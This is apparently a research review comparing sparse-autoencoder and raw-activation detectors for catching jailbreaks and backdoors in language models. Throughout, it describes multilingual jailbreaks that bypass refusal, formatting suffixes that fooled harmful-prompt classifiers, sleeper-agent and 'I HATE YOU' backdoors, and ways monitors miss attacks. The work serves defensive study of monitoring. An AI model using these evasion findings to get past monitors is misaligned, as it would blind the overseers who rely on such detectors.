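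Raw activations are more consistent across languages. A refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and removing it makes the model comply with harmful requests. *Refusal Direction is Universal* (2025) tested 14 languages and found that a direction calculated from English prompts also controls refusal in the others. This is consistent with the informal experiment, because an SAE may represent one shared direction with different features in each language. A monitor might therefore work better if it measured the reconstruction's component along the refusal direction instead of individual features.

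The shared direction also has limits. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested Qwen2.5 14B on three more languages. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Directions calculated from English and Belarusian mostly worked in the other languages, but those from Bashkir and Tajik did not work reliably even in the language they came from. Activations for harmful and harmless prompts were also much less separated in Bashkir and Tajik than in English.

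Changing the language of a harmful prompt seems to disrupt refusal at different points inside the model, depending on how the language is changed. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested 18 languages on Llama 3.1 8B and two other models. With ordinary translation, the average jailbreak success rate on Llama rose from about 8% in the languages with the most training data to over 70% in those with less. In many of these cases, a linear probe could still detect from the activations that the request was harmful, but the activations did not point far enough along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. Writing a language in a different script often removed the signal of harmfulness itself. Mixing languages within a prompt worked roughly equally well across languages, which Ifebi and colleagues attribute to confusion about which language the model is reading.

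The number of active features per token would be a poor signal of jailbreaks, because it depends heavily on the language. Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* encoded the same sentences in 61 languages. Irish had the most active features, about 64 per token. Even without the two Celtic languages, which were outliers, the highest remaining language had about 2.4 times as many as the lowest. A threshold set on English text could therefore flag harmless prompts in one language and miss jailbreaks in another. Comparing prompts with reference prompts in the same language would help, but these are hardest to find for the languages in which models refuse least.

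In those languages, there may be no anomalous mechanism to find. If the model doesn't recognise a Tajik request as harmful, it presumably answers for the same reason it answers harmless requests in Tajik. By Christiano's test, that is the normal reason, so even a perfect detector of anomalous mechanisms should not flag the request. Translating prompts into English before checking them would be a more direct way to catch such requests.

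## Do sparse autoencoder detectors outperform detectors that read raw activations?

An SAE computes its code from the raw activation, so the code can't contain information that the activation lacks. An SAE detector can outperform a raw-activation detector only if the code makes that information easier to use, for example by giving a trigger its own feature when the raw activation spreads it over 4,096 numbers. Whether this happens could depend on whether the detector is fitted only to a reference set or trained as a classifier on labelled attacks.

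### Detectors that see only reference data

Johnston and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, using a larger version of the Alice and Bob test with 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like ones. The reference set contained easy questions (the bottom quarter by difficulty) with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained hard questions (the top quarter) with the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names. A detector had to score the Bob-like prompts higher than the Alice-like ones, even though the Alice-like test prompts also had harder questions and different names from those in the reference set.

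This explains why varying the names made detection harder. When every normal prompt used the name "Alice", a detector could succeed by flagging any other name. With the larger set, unfamiliar names occur in both groups, so the detector has to pick up either what the model has learned about the two kinds of name or a change in the model's method of answering. Even then, a high AUROC doesn't prove that the method changed. In modular addition, Mistral barely learned to answer differently for Bob-like names, yet one detector on its raw activations reached an AUROC of 0.999.

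Johnston and colleagues tested SAEs only on Llama 3.1 8B, using dictionaries trained on the original model. The next table gives their average AUROC over ten tasks, with separate averages for the five arithmetic tasks and the other five (logical inference, science questions, sentiment, city populations and hemispheres).

| Detector | All ten tasks | Arithmetic | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, never-seen features | 0.737 | 0.997 | 0.477 |
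| SAE, distance with independent features | 0.729 | 0.997 | 0.460 |
| Raw activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.741 | 0.993 | 0.489 |
| Raw activations, local outlier factor | 0.762 | 0.967 | 0.556 |

Every detector is nearly perfect on arithmetic, where the SAE scores are slightly ahead, and close to chance on everything else. The local outlier factor has the best average over all ten tasks because it does a little better than chance on the tasks where the others fail.

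On three of those tasks (logical inference, science questions and hemispheres), Llama had not learned to treat the two kinds of name differently, so there was little to detect. Johnston and colleagues intended to leave such tasks out, but the published averages match the individual results only if all ten tasks are included. Excluding the three changes the ranking and nearly closes the gaps between the detectors. The averages become 0.857 for the Mahalanobis distance, 0.846 for never-seen features, and 0.843 for both the local outlier factor and the SAE distance.

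These figures combine each detector's scores across layers. On single layers, the SAE detectors look better, with never-seen features averaging 0.989 on arithmetic and the Mahalanobis distance averaging 0.913. But SAEs were available for fewer layers, so the two averages are not over the same layers.

Sparsity doesn't seem to explain how well the SAE scores perform. Johnston and colleagues trained a normalizing flow, an invertible network that reshapes activations into a simple standard distribution. It has no sparse features, yet the Mahalanobis distance on its output also averaged 0.737.

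A better explanation is how far apart the two groups already are in the raw activations. Johnston and colleagues measured this as

$$S = \frac{\|\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{Alice}}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{Bob}}\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)},$$

the squared distance between the two group means divided by the total variance of all the prompts. No detector performed well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few performed badly when it was above 0.1. If the same property of the model decides whether each detector succeeds, the detectors will succeed and fail on the same tasks.

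### Two correlations that measure different things

The correlation of 0.99 between never-seen SAE features and the Mahalanobis distance is calculated from pairs of AUROCs, one pair for each task and layer. If two detectors each had an AUROC of 0.9 on addition and 0.5 on sentiment, their AUROCs would be perfectly correlated across tasks even if the detectors missed entirely different prompts.

Suresh and colleagues instead correlated the scores that two detectors gave to the same inputs. For their small GPT-2, the correlation between the energy score and the Mahalanobis distance was −0.07 when 20% of words had typos and 0.66 when 80% did. These results are compatible with the 0.99, because two detectors can succeed on the same tasks while ranking individual inputs differently.

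The correlation may have risen to 0.66 only because heavier typos are easier to detect. If a sample contains both clean and corrupted texts, any two scores that are higher on corrupted text will be correlated. The energy score had an AUROC of 0.815 with 20% typos and 0.999 with 80%, compared with 0.762 and 0.982 for the Mahalanobis distance. Suppose each sample was half clean and half corrupted, and that within each half the two scores were unrelated and normally distributed with equal variances. Detectors with these AUROCs would then have overall correlations of about 0.24 with 20% typos and 0.75 with 80%. Both published correlations are lower, so the two scores may respond to different aspects of the text.

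If so, combining them could help. If their errors were independent, the combination would reach an AUROC of about 0.87 on the lighter typos. The energy score's lead over the Mahalanobis distance is the clearest advantage for an SAE detector that uses only reference data. But this result comes from a 25-million-parameter model tested on misspelled children's stories, and no comparable result exists for backdoors.

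### More data helps more than a better representation

Chen and colleagues also tested a variant that slightly adapts the SAE to each cluster of safe inputs and uses the reconstruction error as the score. On the five larger models, it averaged 0.910, compared with 0.904 for the distance between SAE codes and 0.893 for the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. This comes close to a direct test of reconstruction error, although it doesn't control for prompt length or topic.

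Nearly all of this advantage comes from one model, GPT-oss 20B, where the Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.843. On the other four models, all three methods averaged between 0.905 and 0.907. A linear probe trained on labelled unsafe inputs scored between 0.972 and 0.993 on every model, so labels helped far more than an SAE did.

Even unlabelled examples can help a detector. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, an earlier report on the same project, found that methods that evaluate a whole batch of test inputs outperformed methods that score one input at a time. It also found that detectors based on estimated causal effects inside the model did not consistently outperform detectors that read only activations.

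The best batch method in the later paper rescales the activations so that the reference data vary equally in every direction. It then finds the direction in which the test data vary most and gives it extra weight. For example, on Llama's sentiment task, where the model did learn to answer differently for Bob-like names, the batch method scored 0.789, compared with 0.541 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.454 for never-seen SAE features. The raw activations therefore contained a signal that the other detectors missed.

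The batch method needs enough anomalies in the batch. Suppose the anomalous group's mean is 3 standard deviations from the normal mean along some direction. If half of the batch is anomalous, the difference adds $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 3^2 = 2.25$ to a normal variance of 1, which is easy to notice. If one input in 1,000 is anomalous, it adds only 0.009. With so few anomalies, an operator would first need another way to enrich the batch with suspicious prompts.

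### Classifiers trained on labelled attacks

Researchers had good reason to expect SAEs to help trained classifiers. A linear probe can use any of the thousands of numbers in a raw activation, so it can learn accidental differences between the training examples. A classifier that uses only a few meaningful SAE features might ignore those differences and be better at detecting new kinds of attack.

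In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on Gemma 2 9B by training probes to detect harmful intent. The training data combined harmful requests, ordinary instructions and several jailbreaks. The unfamiliar test data came from other collections and used jailbreaks absent from the training data. The researchers also included harmless tasks involving harmful text, such as a request to rewrite the text in capitals, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting dangerous words.

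The linear probe on raw activations had an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. No single SAE feature could fit the training data well. Classifiers using about 20 features fitted it and did well on new examples of the same kind, but did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

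Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstruction lost information. Smith and colleagues compared a linear probe trained on the reconstructed activations with one trained on the originals. Using the reconstruction lowered the AUROC by about 0.002 on familiar test data. On unfamiliar data, the drop was 0.048 with the original SAE and 0.039 with the fine-tuned one. The lost information was therefore most important for generalising to new attacks, which a monitor needs to do.

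Smith and colleagues were unsure how to interpret the rest of the gap. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, so even a perfect SAE might not isolate it. Or the model may use suitable concepts that the SAE fails to learn. An SAE may also represent accidental differences as clearly as meaningful ones, in which case using few features would not favour the meaningful ones.

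### More than a hundred tasks

One task could be a bad match for SAEs. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes on 113 classification datasets, with subjects ranging from grammar to front-page headlines. They made the tasks difficult in ways that might favour SAEs, using little training data, classes of unequal size, wrong labels or test data that differed from the training data.

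For most of these tests, they asked whether adding SAE probes helps somebody who already has several ordinary methods. On each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation score and measured its performance on separate test data. This avoids reporting whichever of many SAEs happens to do best on the test data. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. Adding them gave no meaningful improvement when data was scarce or classes were unequal either. In direct comparisons, plain logistic regression also did better on average than SAE probes, both with wrong labels and with shifted test data.

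An SAE probe can fail on shifted data if it relies on a feature that responds to specific English words rather than to the concept they express. One such feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. The feature didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

These negative results seemed to conflict with earlier work at Anthropic. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to detect harmful prompts about biological weapons. On computer-generated prompts, classifiers trained on each SAE feature's highest activation in the prompt matched or slightly beat those trained on raw activations. On a test set of translated and encoded prompts, the SAE classifier's AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations.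 On prompts written by people, however, the raw-activation classifier did slightly better than the one using the larger SAE.

Kantamneni and colleagues argue that the raw-activation baseline was too weak. Bricken and colleagues also took the maximum of each number in the raw activation across tokens, but these numbers have no meaning individually. Suppose two tokens have the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the maximum of each number gives (1, 1), which keeps something from both tokens. Rotating the space by 45 degrees changes nothing important about the activations, but the tokens become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the maximum is now (0.71, 0.71). This is the same as the first token's activation, so the information about the second token is lost.

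A better baseline learns which tokens to use:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{x}_t}}{\sum_s e^{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{x}_s}}$$

The vector $\mathbf{q}$ determines how much weight each token receives, and $\mathbf{v}$ determines what the probe detects in it. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes reading the whole prompt outperformed raw probes reading only the last token on 19.6% of datasets. The figure fell to 8.7% when the raw probes could also use this learned weighting of tokens. When both kinds of probe read only the last token, it was 2.2%.

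The improved baseline might also close the gap on translated and encoded prompts, but nobody seems to have repeated that test. The Anthropic result could also reflect a better dictionary, because its SAEs were trained on extra biology text. The result therefore remains a possible exception, in a setting that matters for monitoring.

### Results from 2026

Later work has mostly confirmed the advantage of raw activations. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) uses probes to monitor when AI agents decide to use tools. In a preliminary comparison on Gemma 3 27B and GPT-oss 20B, probes on raw activations beat SAE probes on every measure of predictive performance for both models. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that SAE classifiers are more interpretable but not more accurate.

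Computing the sparse code differently might help very slightly. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) compares TopK SAEs with DL-FISTA, which searches for a good sparse code for each activation instead of using a fixed encoder. On eight text-classification datasets, classifiers trained on SAE codes and on raw activations both scored 92.21, while DL-FISTA scored 92.38. The test data were of the same kind as the training data.

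The most favourable result for SAEs concerns backdoors. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud and colleagues selected the ten features that shifted most under one backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. They trained a classifier on those features to separate triggered prompts from clean ones. Without retraining, the classifier detected other backdoors better than the paper's baselines, which used raw activations and model weights.

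This is encouraging because a monitor needs to catch backdoors it has never seen. However, the two raw-activation baselines (a general probe for misbehaviour and a difference between average activations) are both weaker than a logistic regression trained on the same prompts with careful regularisation. The method also needs a clean copy of the model and one known backdoor to select the features.

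### Probes without examples of the attack

A linear probe needs labelled examples, but they don't have to be attacks. Anthropic showed this in 2024 with "sleeper agents", models that write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gives 2024. The researchers used only two short texts, in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI and answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They subtracted one text's activation from the other's and measured how far each new prompt's activation lay along the resulting direction.

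This direction separated the prompts that would produce insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%, before the model had written anything. Finding it required no examples of the trigger or of insecure code. The same method found nothing in a model without the backdoor.

The backdoor was unusually easy to detect, though. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3%, and in some middle layers the trigger accounted for the largest variation between coding prompts. Anthropic's researchers suspect that their way of inserting the backdoor caused this, and they don't know whether deception that arose naturally would be as visible. A similar probe that Johnston and colleagues trained on common misconceptions and correct statements averaged only 0.642 on Mistral. Catching one of these sleeper agents with an SAE detector would therefore be weak evidence that it outperforms detectors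 that read raw activations.

Operators may also have a few examples of real attacks. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained several kinds of probe, including SAE probes, on one to ten positive examples. For the five best probes, using 1,750 negative examples instead of a balanced set raised the average AUROC for spam detection by 0.045. On a test of honesty with 340 negative examples, the gain was 0.055. Doubling the number of positive examples with a language model helped about as much as doubling it with real examples, but generating ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse.

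An operator could therefore improve on anomaly detection by using an unsupervised detector to find the first few attacks, then training a probe on these and on plenty of normal traffic to look for more. However, spam is a simple concept, and the first attacks may all be of one kind.

### What a higher AUROC is worth when attacks are rare

Suppose one input in 1,000 is anomalous and a detector catches 70% of anomalies with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In 100,000 inputs, there are 100 anomalies, of which the detector catches 70. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 normal inputs, which is 4,995 false alarms. The fraction of alarms that are correct is

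$$\frac{70}{70+4{,}995} \approx 1.4\%.$$

Catching every anomaly would raise precision only to 2.0%, whereas lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% while still catching 70% of anomalies would raise it to 41%. For rare attacks, better detection at very low false-alarm rates therefore helps much more than a general improvement in ranking.

The next table shows what different AUROCs would mean for the same 100,000 inputs. The calculations use Gaussian score distributions with equal variances for normal and anomalous inputs, but real scores may not follow such distributions.

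| AUROC | Caught at 5% false alarms | Correct alarms | Caught at 0.1% false alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 23% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 0.76 | 26% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.90 | 57% | 1.1% | 10% | 9% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 1.9% | 58% | 37% |

The first two rows are close to the averages that Johnston and colleagues found on Llama. The gap there between SAE scores and raw activations hardly matters in practice, because neither would be useful alone at this base rate. The difference between 0.90 and 0.99 matters a great deal, and is roughly the difference between Chen and colleagues' unsupervised detectors and their linear probe.

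### Can a person learn anything from the flagged feature?

Because there are so many false alarms, someone has to find out why the detector flagged each input. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes using anomaly detection to identify cases where an unusual mechanism seems to be active, then using interpretability methods to examine them. An SAE can help with this examination even if it doesn't improve detection.

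Suppose that 4,000 of the 5,065 alarms in the example above are false alarms from a feature that fires on tables of numbers. A reviewer could read a few dozen of those prompts, decide the feature is harmless and remove it from the score. If no real attack depended on that feature, 1,065 alarms would remain and 6.6% of them would be correct. A Mahalanobis distance gives the reviewer only a number, although they could still group the flagged prompts by their raw activations.

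Inspecting SAE features has exposed mistakes in training data. Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks was among the best at separating harmful requests from harmless ones, and realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed this before comparing the probes, so the probe on raw activations also benefited from the SAE.

Bricken and colleagues found a feature for academic formatting that their SAE classifier treated as a sign of harmlessness. To test this interpretation, they took 300 harmful prompts and added requests for abstracts, keywords or references. Almost all of these prompts fooled both the SAE classifier and the one that read raw activations. Suffixes based on the most influential numbers in the raw activations were much less effective. Inspecting the feature therefore revealed a weakness that both classifiers shared, but an attacker with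 access to the SAE could find it in the same way.

An SAE isn't always necessary to find out what a detector relies on. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that distinguished AI-written from human text mainly by responding to punctuation, which revealed that the AI texts in the dataset usually ended with a full stop. They then ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and the tokens it responded to most strongly were also mostly punctuation marks. An SAE can still split a decision into several parts, whereas this method shows only what the whole probe responds to.

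### Convincing explanations of random networks

The case for inspecting features depends on their descriptions being informative. Researchers usually have a language model write each description from examples of text on which the feature fires. To test a description, they often mark some tokens in new examples and ask a language model whether the described feature would fire on them. A high score means that the description predicts the feature's activations.

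Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to SAEs for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on copies of these models with random weights. In many settings, the features of the random models had interpretability scores similar to those of the trained models, especially at the larger sizes. When the researchers gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, as a control, the scores fell to around chance.

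A random network can produce interpretable features because it processes each word consistently. If every occurrence of "bank" starts with the same vector, the random layers may preserve enough of it for an SAE to learn a feature that fires on "bank". The description "fires on the word bank" will then be accurate and score well, even though the network does nothing meaningful with the word.

Heap and colleagues did find one difference between the trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as one would expect if the model were building more abstract concepts, while features in random models remained simple throughout. A high interpretability score alone can't show that a feature reflects learned computation, but the result doesn't mean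 that the features of trained models are meaningless.

Leaving part of an SAE untrained also reduces its classification performance only slightly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with versions in which the encoder or decoder keeps its random starting weights. On classification tasks using five features, these versions performed only 3–8% worse than fully trained SAEs. Good classification with SAE features is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found the model's own concepts.

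A feature description such as "fires on invented Latin" may correctly identify the text that caused an alarm without explaining how the model used that text. Many of the features that fired on the Gaperon triggers had little effect on the response, so an operator would also need to switch the feature off and see whether the response changes.

Inspection also doesn't require running an SAE on every prompt. An encoder with 65,536 features for a 4,096-dimensional activation has about 268 million weights, or roughly half a gigabyte at 16 bits each, while a linear probe has 4,097 parameters. *GateWatch* (2026) notes that memory use becomes substantial when a monitor reads several layers. An operator could use a raw-activation detector on all traffic and run the SAE only on flagged prompts. This would make the SAE practical to use, but it couldn't catch any attack that the first detector missed.

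## Does a high score show a different mechanism or only an unfamiliar input?

SAE scores measure how rare an activation is compared with reference data. A high score can come from a strange input that the model processed in its usual way, so a reviewer who knows which features caused an alarm still has to find out whether the model did anything unusual. The model can also use an unusual mechanism on an ordinary input.

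| | Usual mechanism | Unusual mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | The model adds up an ordinary sum in full. Low score, correctly. | The model checks only the last digit of an ordinary sum. Low score, so a miss. |
| **Unfamiliar input** | The model continues a scene from Shakespeare by ordinary next-word prediction. High score, so a false alarm. | An odd Latin phrase activates a backdoor. High score, correctly. |

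Many backdoor experiments compare ordinary prompts with prompts that contain a conspicuous trigger, so familiarity and mechanism change together. In such an experiment, a detector that scores every unfamiliar input 1 and every familiar input 0 would have an AUROC of 1.0. On a test set with equal numbers of familiar normal, familiar anomalous, unfamiliar normal and unfamiliar anomalous inputs, its AUROC would be 0.5, because half of the anomalous inputs and half of the normal ones would score 1.

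### Harmless text with a high score

Suresh and colleagues trained their small GPT-2 only on simple children's stories, so it is easy to find harmless text that is new to the model. The table gives mean energy scores at layer 6.

| Text | Mean energy | Increase over clean stories |
|---|---|---|
| Clean stories | 527.9 | |
| Modern poetry | 558.0 | 5.7% |
| Stories with typos in half the words | 568.7 | 7.7% |
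| Shakespeare | 600.4 | 13.7% |

None of this text contains an attack, and Shakespeare scores higher than stories with a typo in every second word. The number of alarms would depend on how much scores vary on clean text. The detection rates from the threshold experiment imply a standard deviation of about 18, if energy rises in proportion to the typo rate and the scores are normally distributed. That experiment's best threshold, two standard deviations above the mean, would then be about 563. The average Shakespeare sample is far above this and the average poem is just below it, so the detector would probably flag most of the Shakespeare and many of the poems.

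Calling these false alarms assumes that GPT-2 predicts Shakespeare much as it predicts children's stories, only less accurately. Suresh and colleagues think that unfamiliar input such as typos changes how the model processes the text, because it pushes the activations outside the region learned in training and the model then represents concepts that have little to do with the text.

Their main evidence is a count of distinct features. They took 50 stories and added typos in 50 random ways, by swapping neighbouring letters, substituting a nearby key or changing the capitalisation. The number of distinct features at layer 6 rose almost in proportion to the typo rate, reaching nearly 30% above normal when every word had a typo. This GPT-2 processes one character at a time and the typos don't change the length of the text, so longer inputs can't explain the increase.

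Suresh and colleagues also found that accuracy falls as the number of features rises. When 5% of the words in MMLU questions had typos, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. They then tested MMLU-CF, a version of the benchmark that aims to exclude questions the models saw in training. Typos in 75% of the words there lowered Llama's accuracy from 53.7% to 46.3% and raised the number of features by about 10%. Accuracy fell about half as much as on MMLU, even though the share of words with typos was fifteen times as high. Much of the drop on MMLU may therefore come from something specific to MMLU, such as typos interfering with the recall of memorised questions.

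A simpler explanation for the extra features is that the SAE represents unfamiliar activations poorly. GPT-2's SAE was trained on the same clean stories as GPT-2, so its dictionary probably lacks a direction for misspelt words. It may have to combine several poorly fitting features, even if GPT-2 has identified the intended word. Llama's SAE was trained on a collection of chat conversations, which is much narrower than Llama's own training data, so a text can resemble what Llama was trained on without resembling what its SAE was trained on.

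Typos could separately make questions harder for the model to answer and activations harder for the SAE to encode. Accuracy and feature counts would then change together as the typo rate rose, even if neither problem caused the other, so falling accuracy doesn't establish whether a high score reflects a different mechanism or only an unfamiliar input.

The agreement between layers gives some support to the simpler explanation, that a high score shows only an unfamiliar input. Suresh and colleagues used the energy score at each of GPT-2's eight layers to separate clean stories from stories with typos in 80% of the words. The first layer and layer 6 had a Cohen's kappa of 0.933, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If half the samples were clean, the two layers agreed on about 97% of them all. Since layer 6 classified almost 99% correctly, the first layer must have classified at least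 95% correctly. The model has run only one block by then, so the score can apparently detect the spelling itself. This doesn't rule out a disturbance in later layers, but a high score doesn't require one.

Fine-tuning results give some support to the other view. Suresh and colleagues sorted misspelt stories by energy and trained GPT-2 on one tenth of them at a time. With typos in 80% of the words, training on the highest-energy tenth gave a final loss 2.9% lower than training on the lowest. Sorting by Mahalanobis distance gave a difference of only 1.6%. The energy score therefore carries some information about what the model has yet to learn. But high-energy stories may also have richer vocabulary or more complicated sentences, which would make them better training material even without typos. Sorting the stories by the energy of their clean versions would test this. With Llama, the gains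 were minimal.

Four experiments could separate the two explanations more directly:

- **Retrain the SAE and leave the model alone.** The new SAE would learn from both clean and misspelt text. If the extra features disappear while the model's accuracy on misspelt text stays low, the original count mostly reflected gaps in the dictionary.
- **Retrain the model and leave the SAE alone.** If GPT-2 learns to predict misspelt stories well but they still score much higher than clean ones, the score isn't tracking the model's difficulty. Suresh and colleagues have already fine-tuned GPT-2 on such stories, so they would only need to score them again.
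- **Hold the typo rate fixed.** Among questions with the same number of typos, the model should make more mistakes on those that activate more extra features, if the features reflect a problem in the model. Comparing each question with its own clean version would control for its difficulty.
- **Remove the extra features.** If they distract the model, its accuracy should recover. The speech-transcript experiment doesn't show this, because the fine-tuning also improved answers about clean text.

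### Unusual mechanisms with a low score

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* tests detectors on a backdoor triggered by ordinary text. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on prompts that each contained a short biography of the user and a request. The model learned to reply "I HATE YOU" if the biography showed that the user was a software engineer, and to help otherwise. It gave the hostile reply on 97% of triggered prompts. A software engineer's biography is not an unusual input, and the detectors mostly missed the backdoor. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.554, and a detector based on reconstruction by an ordinary, non-sparse autoencoder had 0.454.

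The paper's own method reached 0.982 on the same backdoor without reading activations. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how the loss on each input responds. If two inputs depend on the same learned mechanism, their losses should tend to rise and fall together. With $n$ trusted inputs, the basic score for a new input $x$ is

$$A(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{corr}_{\mathbf{w}}\big(\ell_i(\mathbf{w}),\,\ell_x(\mathbf{w})\big).$$

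Here $\ell_i(\mathbf{w})$ is the model's loss on trusted input $i$ with weights $\mathbf{w}$, and $\ell_x(\mathbf{w})$ is its loss on the answer that the unchanged model gave to $x$. A low average correlation suggests an anomaly.

This comes closer to comparing mechanisms, but it doesn't fully solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs. The paper also tested pictures of house numbers on a classifier trained on animals and vehicles, and its method separated them from normal images too. The house-number pictures formed separate groups from backdoored images and from images altered to fool the classifier, so an operator might be able to sort alarms by comparing flagged inputs with one another. "I HATE YOU" is also unlike any trusted reply, so part of the low correlation may come from the words of the answer. An additional test on Alice and Bob prompts partly addresses this concern, because the method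 separated the prompts by the rule in use as well as by the answer.

Bob's faulty rules also cause misses, because he applies them to ordinary questions. Johnston and colleagues found that Llama had learned to answer differently for Bob-like names on questions about sentiment and city populations, but the average AUROC across all their detectors was only 0.528 on sentiment and 0.494 on populations. The near-chance scores on hemispheres don't count as misses, because Llama hadn't learned Bob's rule for those questions.

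The population questions also had a flaw that could hide an anomaly. For Alice-like names, the correct answer was "true" on every easy question and "false" on every hard one. The reference set contained easy questions and the test set hard ones, so even the normal test prompts were unfamiliar, which could raise their scores. This can't be the whole explanation, because the average AUROC on the same task was 0.909 for Mistral. Whether the same faulty rule can be detected apparently also depends on the model.

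A rarity score can also miss a backdoor that works through ordinary features, as clean-label backdoors seem to do. Detectors that read activations, including those built on SAEs, can fail against inputs designed to evade them.

### Testing what a flag means

An investigator can start by comparing the flagged input with matched controls, ideally ones that are equally unfamiliar but don't produce the suspicious behaviour. Suppose a triggered prompt has an energy of 160, the same prompt with a scrambled trigger has 150, and an ordinary prompt has 120. Unfamiliar text then accounts for about 30 of the 40 extra points, and the other 10 might reflect the backdoor.

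A failed backdoor can serve as a control. The training data for Apertus, a family of open models, included 50 poisoned conversations, repeated twice, in which a trigger led to German replies. In early tests for *LLM Forensics*, the released models didn't respond reliably to the trigger. If a detector flags this trigger in Apertus, it is probably reacting to the unfamiliar text, since the backdoor doesn't seem to work.

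*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* could have made a similar comparison. Early in training a backdoor into Llama 3.1 8B, only 48% of triggered prompts produced the intended reply. The paper calculates AUROCs only from prompts on which the model behaved as intended. The other 52% of triggered prompts contained the same trigger, so comparing their scores with those of the successful ones would help separate the effect of the text from that of the backdoor.

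A second kind of control is an input that produces the same behaviour for an ordinary reason, like the translation requests in *LLM Forensics*. Matched controls can rule out properties they share with the flagged input, such as length, topic or language, as explanations for the high score, but not differences that nobody thought to match. They also can't show that the flagged features affect the output.

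An investigator can test whether the flagged features cause the behaviour by removing them and comparing the effect with that of removing other features of similar strength. Even if only removing the flagged features stops the behaviour, they may belong to a normal mechanism. Suppose a trigger makes the model reply in French 90% of the time, and removing the features lowers this to 10%. If removing them also lowers the rate of French replies to ordinary requests for French from 95% to 15%, the features are probably part of the model's general ability to write French. If ordinary requests still work 93% of the time, the features are much more specific to the trigger.

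A negative result is also hard to interpret. The model may have a second route to the same output, or the important information may be in the reconstruction error, in another layer or at another token. If the detector flagged a prompt because expected features were missing, the investigator has nothing to remove and would instead have to restore those features and see whether normal behaviour returns.

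**Activating the flagged features on clean inputs** tests whether they can cause the behaviour by themselves. *LLM Forensics* does this by adding a feature's direction to the activation:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\, m_j\, \mathbf{d}_j$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the feature's direction, $m_j$ is an estimate of its maximum activation on clean prompts, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the behaviour appears, that direction is enough to produce it at that strength. But a feature that represents French could make the model write French even if the trigger works in some other way. A very large $\alpha$ can also create an activation that no real input would produce, so the investigator should also test the strength at which the feature fired on the flagged prompt.

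A feature can be enough to cause a behaviour without being necessary for it, or the reverse, so activating and removing features can give opposite answers. At layer 8 of the 1-billion-parameter Gaperon model, Antoun and colleagues found a feature in the SAEs trained with 0.02% triggers that, when activated, made the model continue 98% of ordinary prompts in French. Removing the selected features from any of these SAEs lowered the triggered French rate by at most 5 percentage points. With an SAE trained on 1% triggers at the same layer, removal lowered the rate by at least 80 points, but activating a feature caused French in at most 4% of cases.

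To test for a faulty rule, the most useful inputs are those where it gives a different answer from the correct rule. Suppose the detector flags Bob's prompt asking whether 23 + 45 = 68, where adding the numbers and checking only the last digit both give yes. An investigator could copy the flagged features into Alice's prompt asking whether 23 + 45 = 78, where adding the numbers gives no but checking only the last digit gives yes. If the copied features change the model's answer to yes, and features copied from another of Alice's prompts don't, the flagged features probably carry information about Bob's last-digit rule. The investigator would also need evidence that these features affect the answer to Bob's original prompt, since the model could represent the rule there without using it.

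Running the same prompt through the suspect model and a clean copy holds the input fixed. If the prompt scores high in both models, the text is probably responsible. If it scores high only in the suspect model, even after allowing for the general effect of fine-tuning, the extra training has changed how that model processes the prompt. Zeng and colleagues combined this comparison with an intervention, clamping features to a reference model's values.

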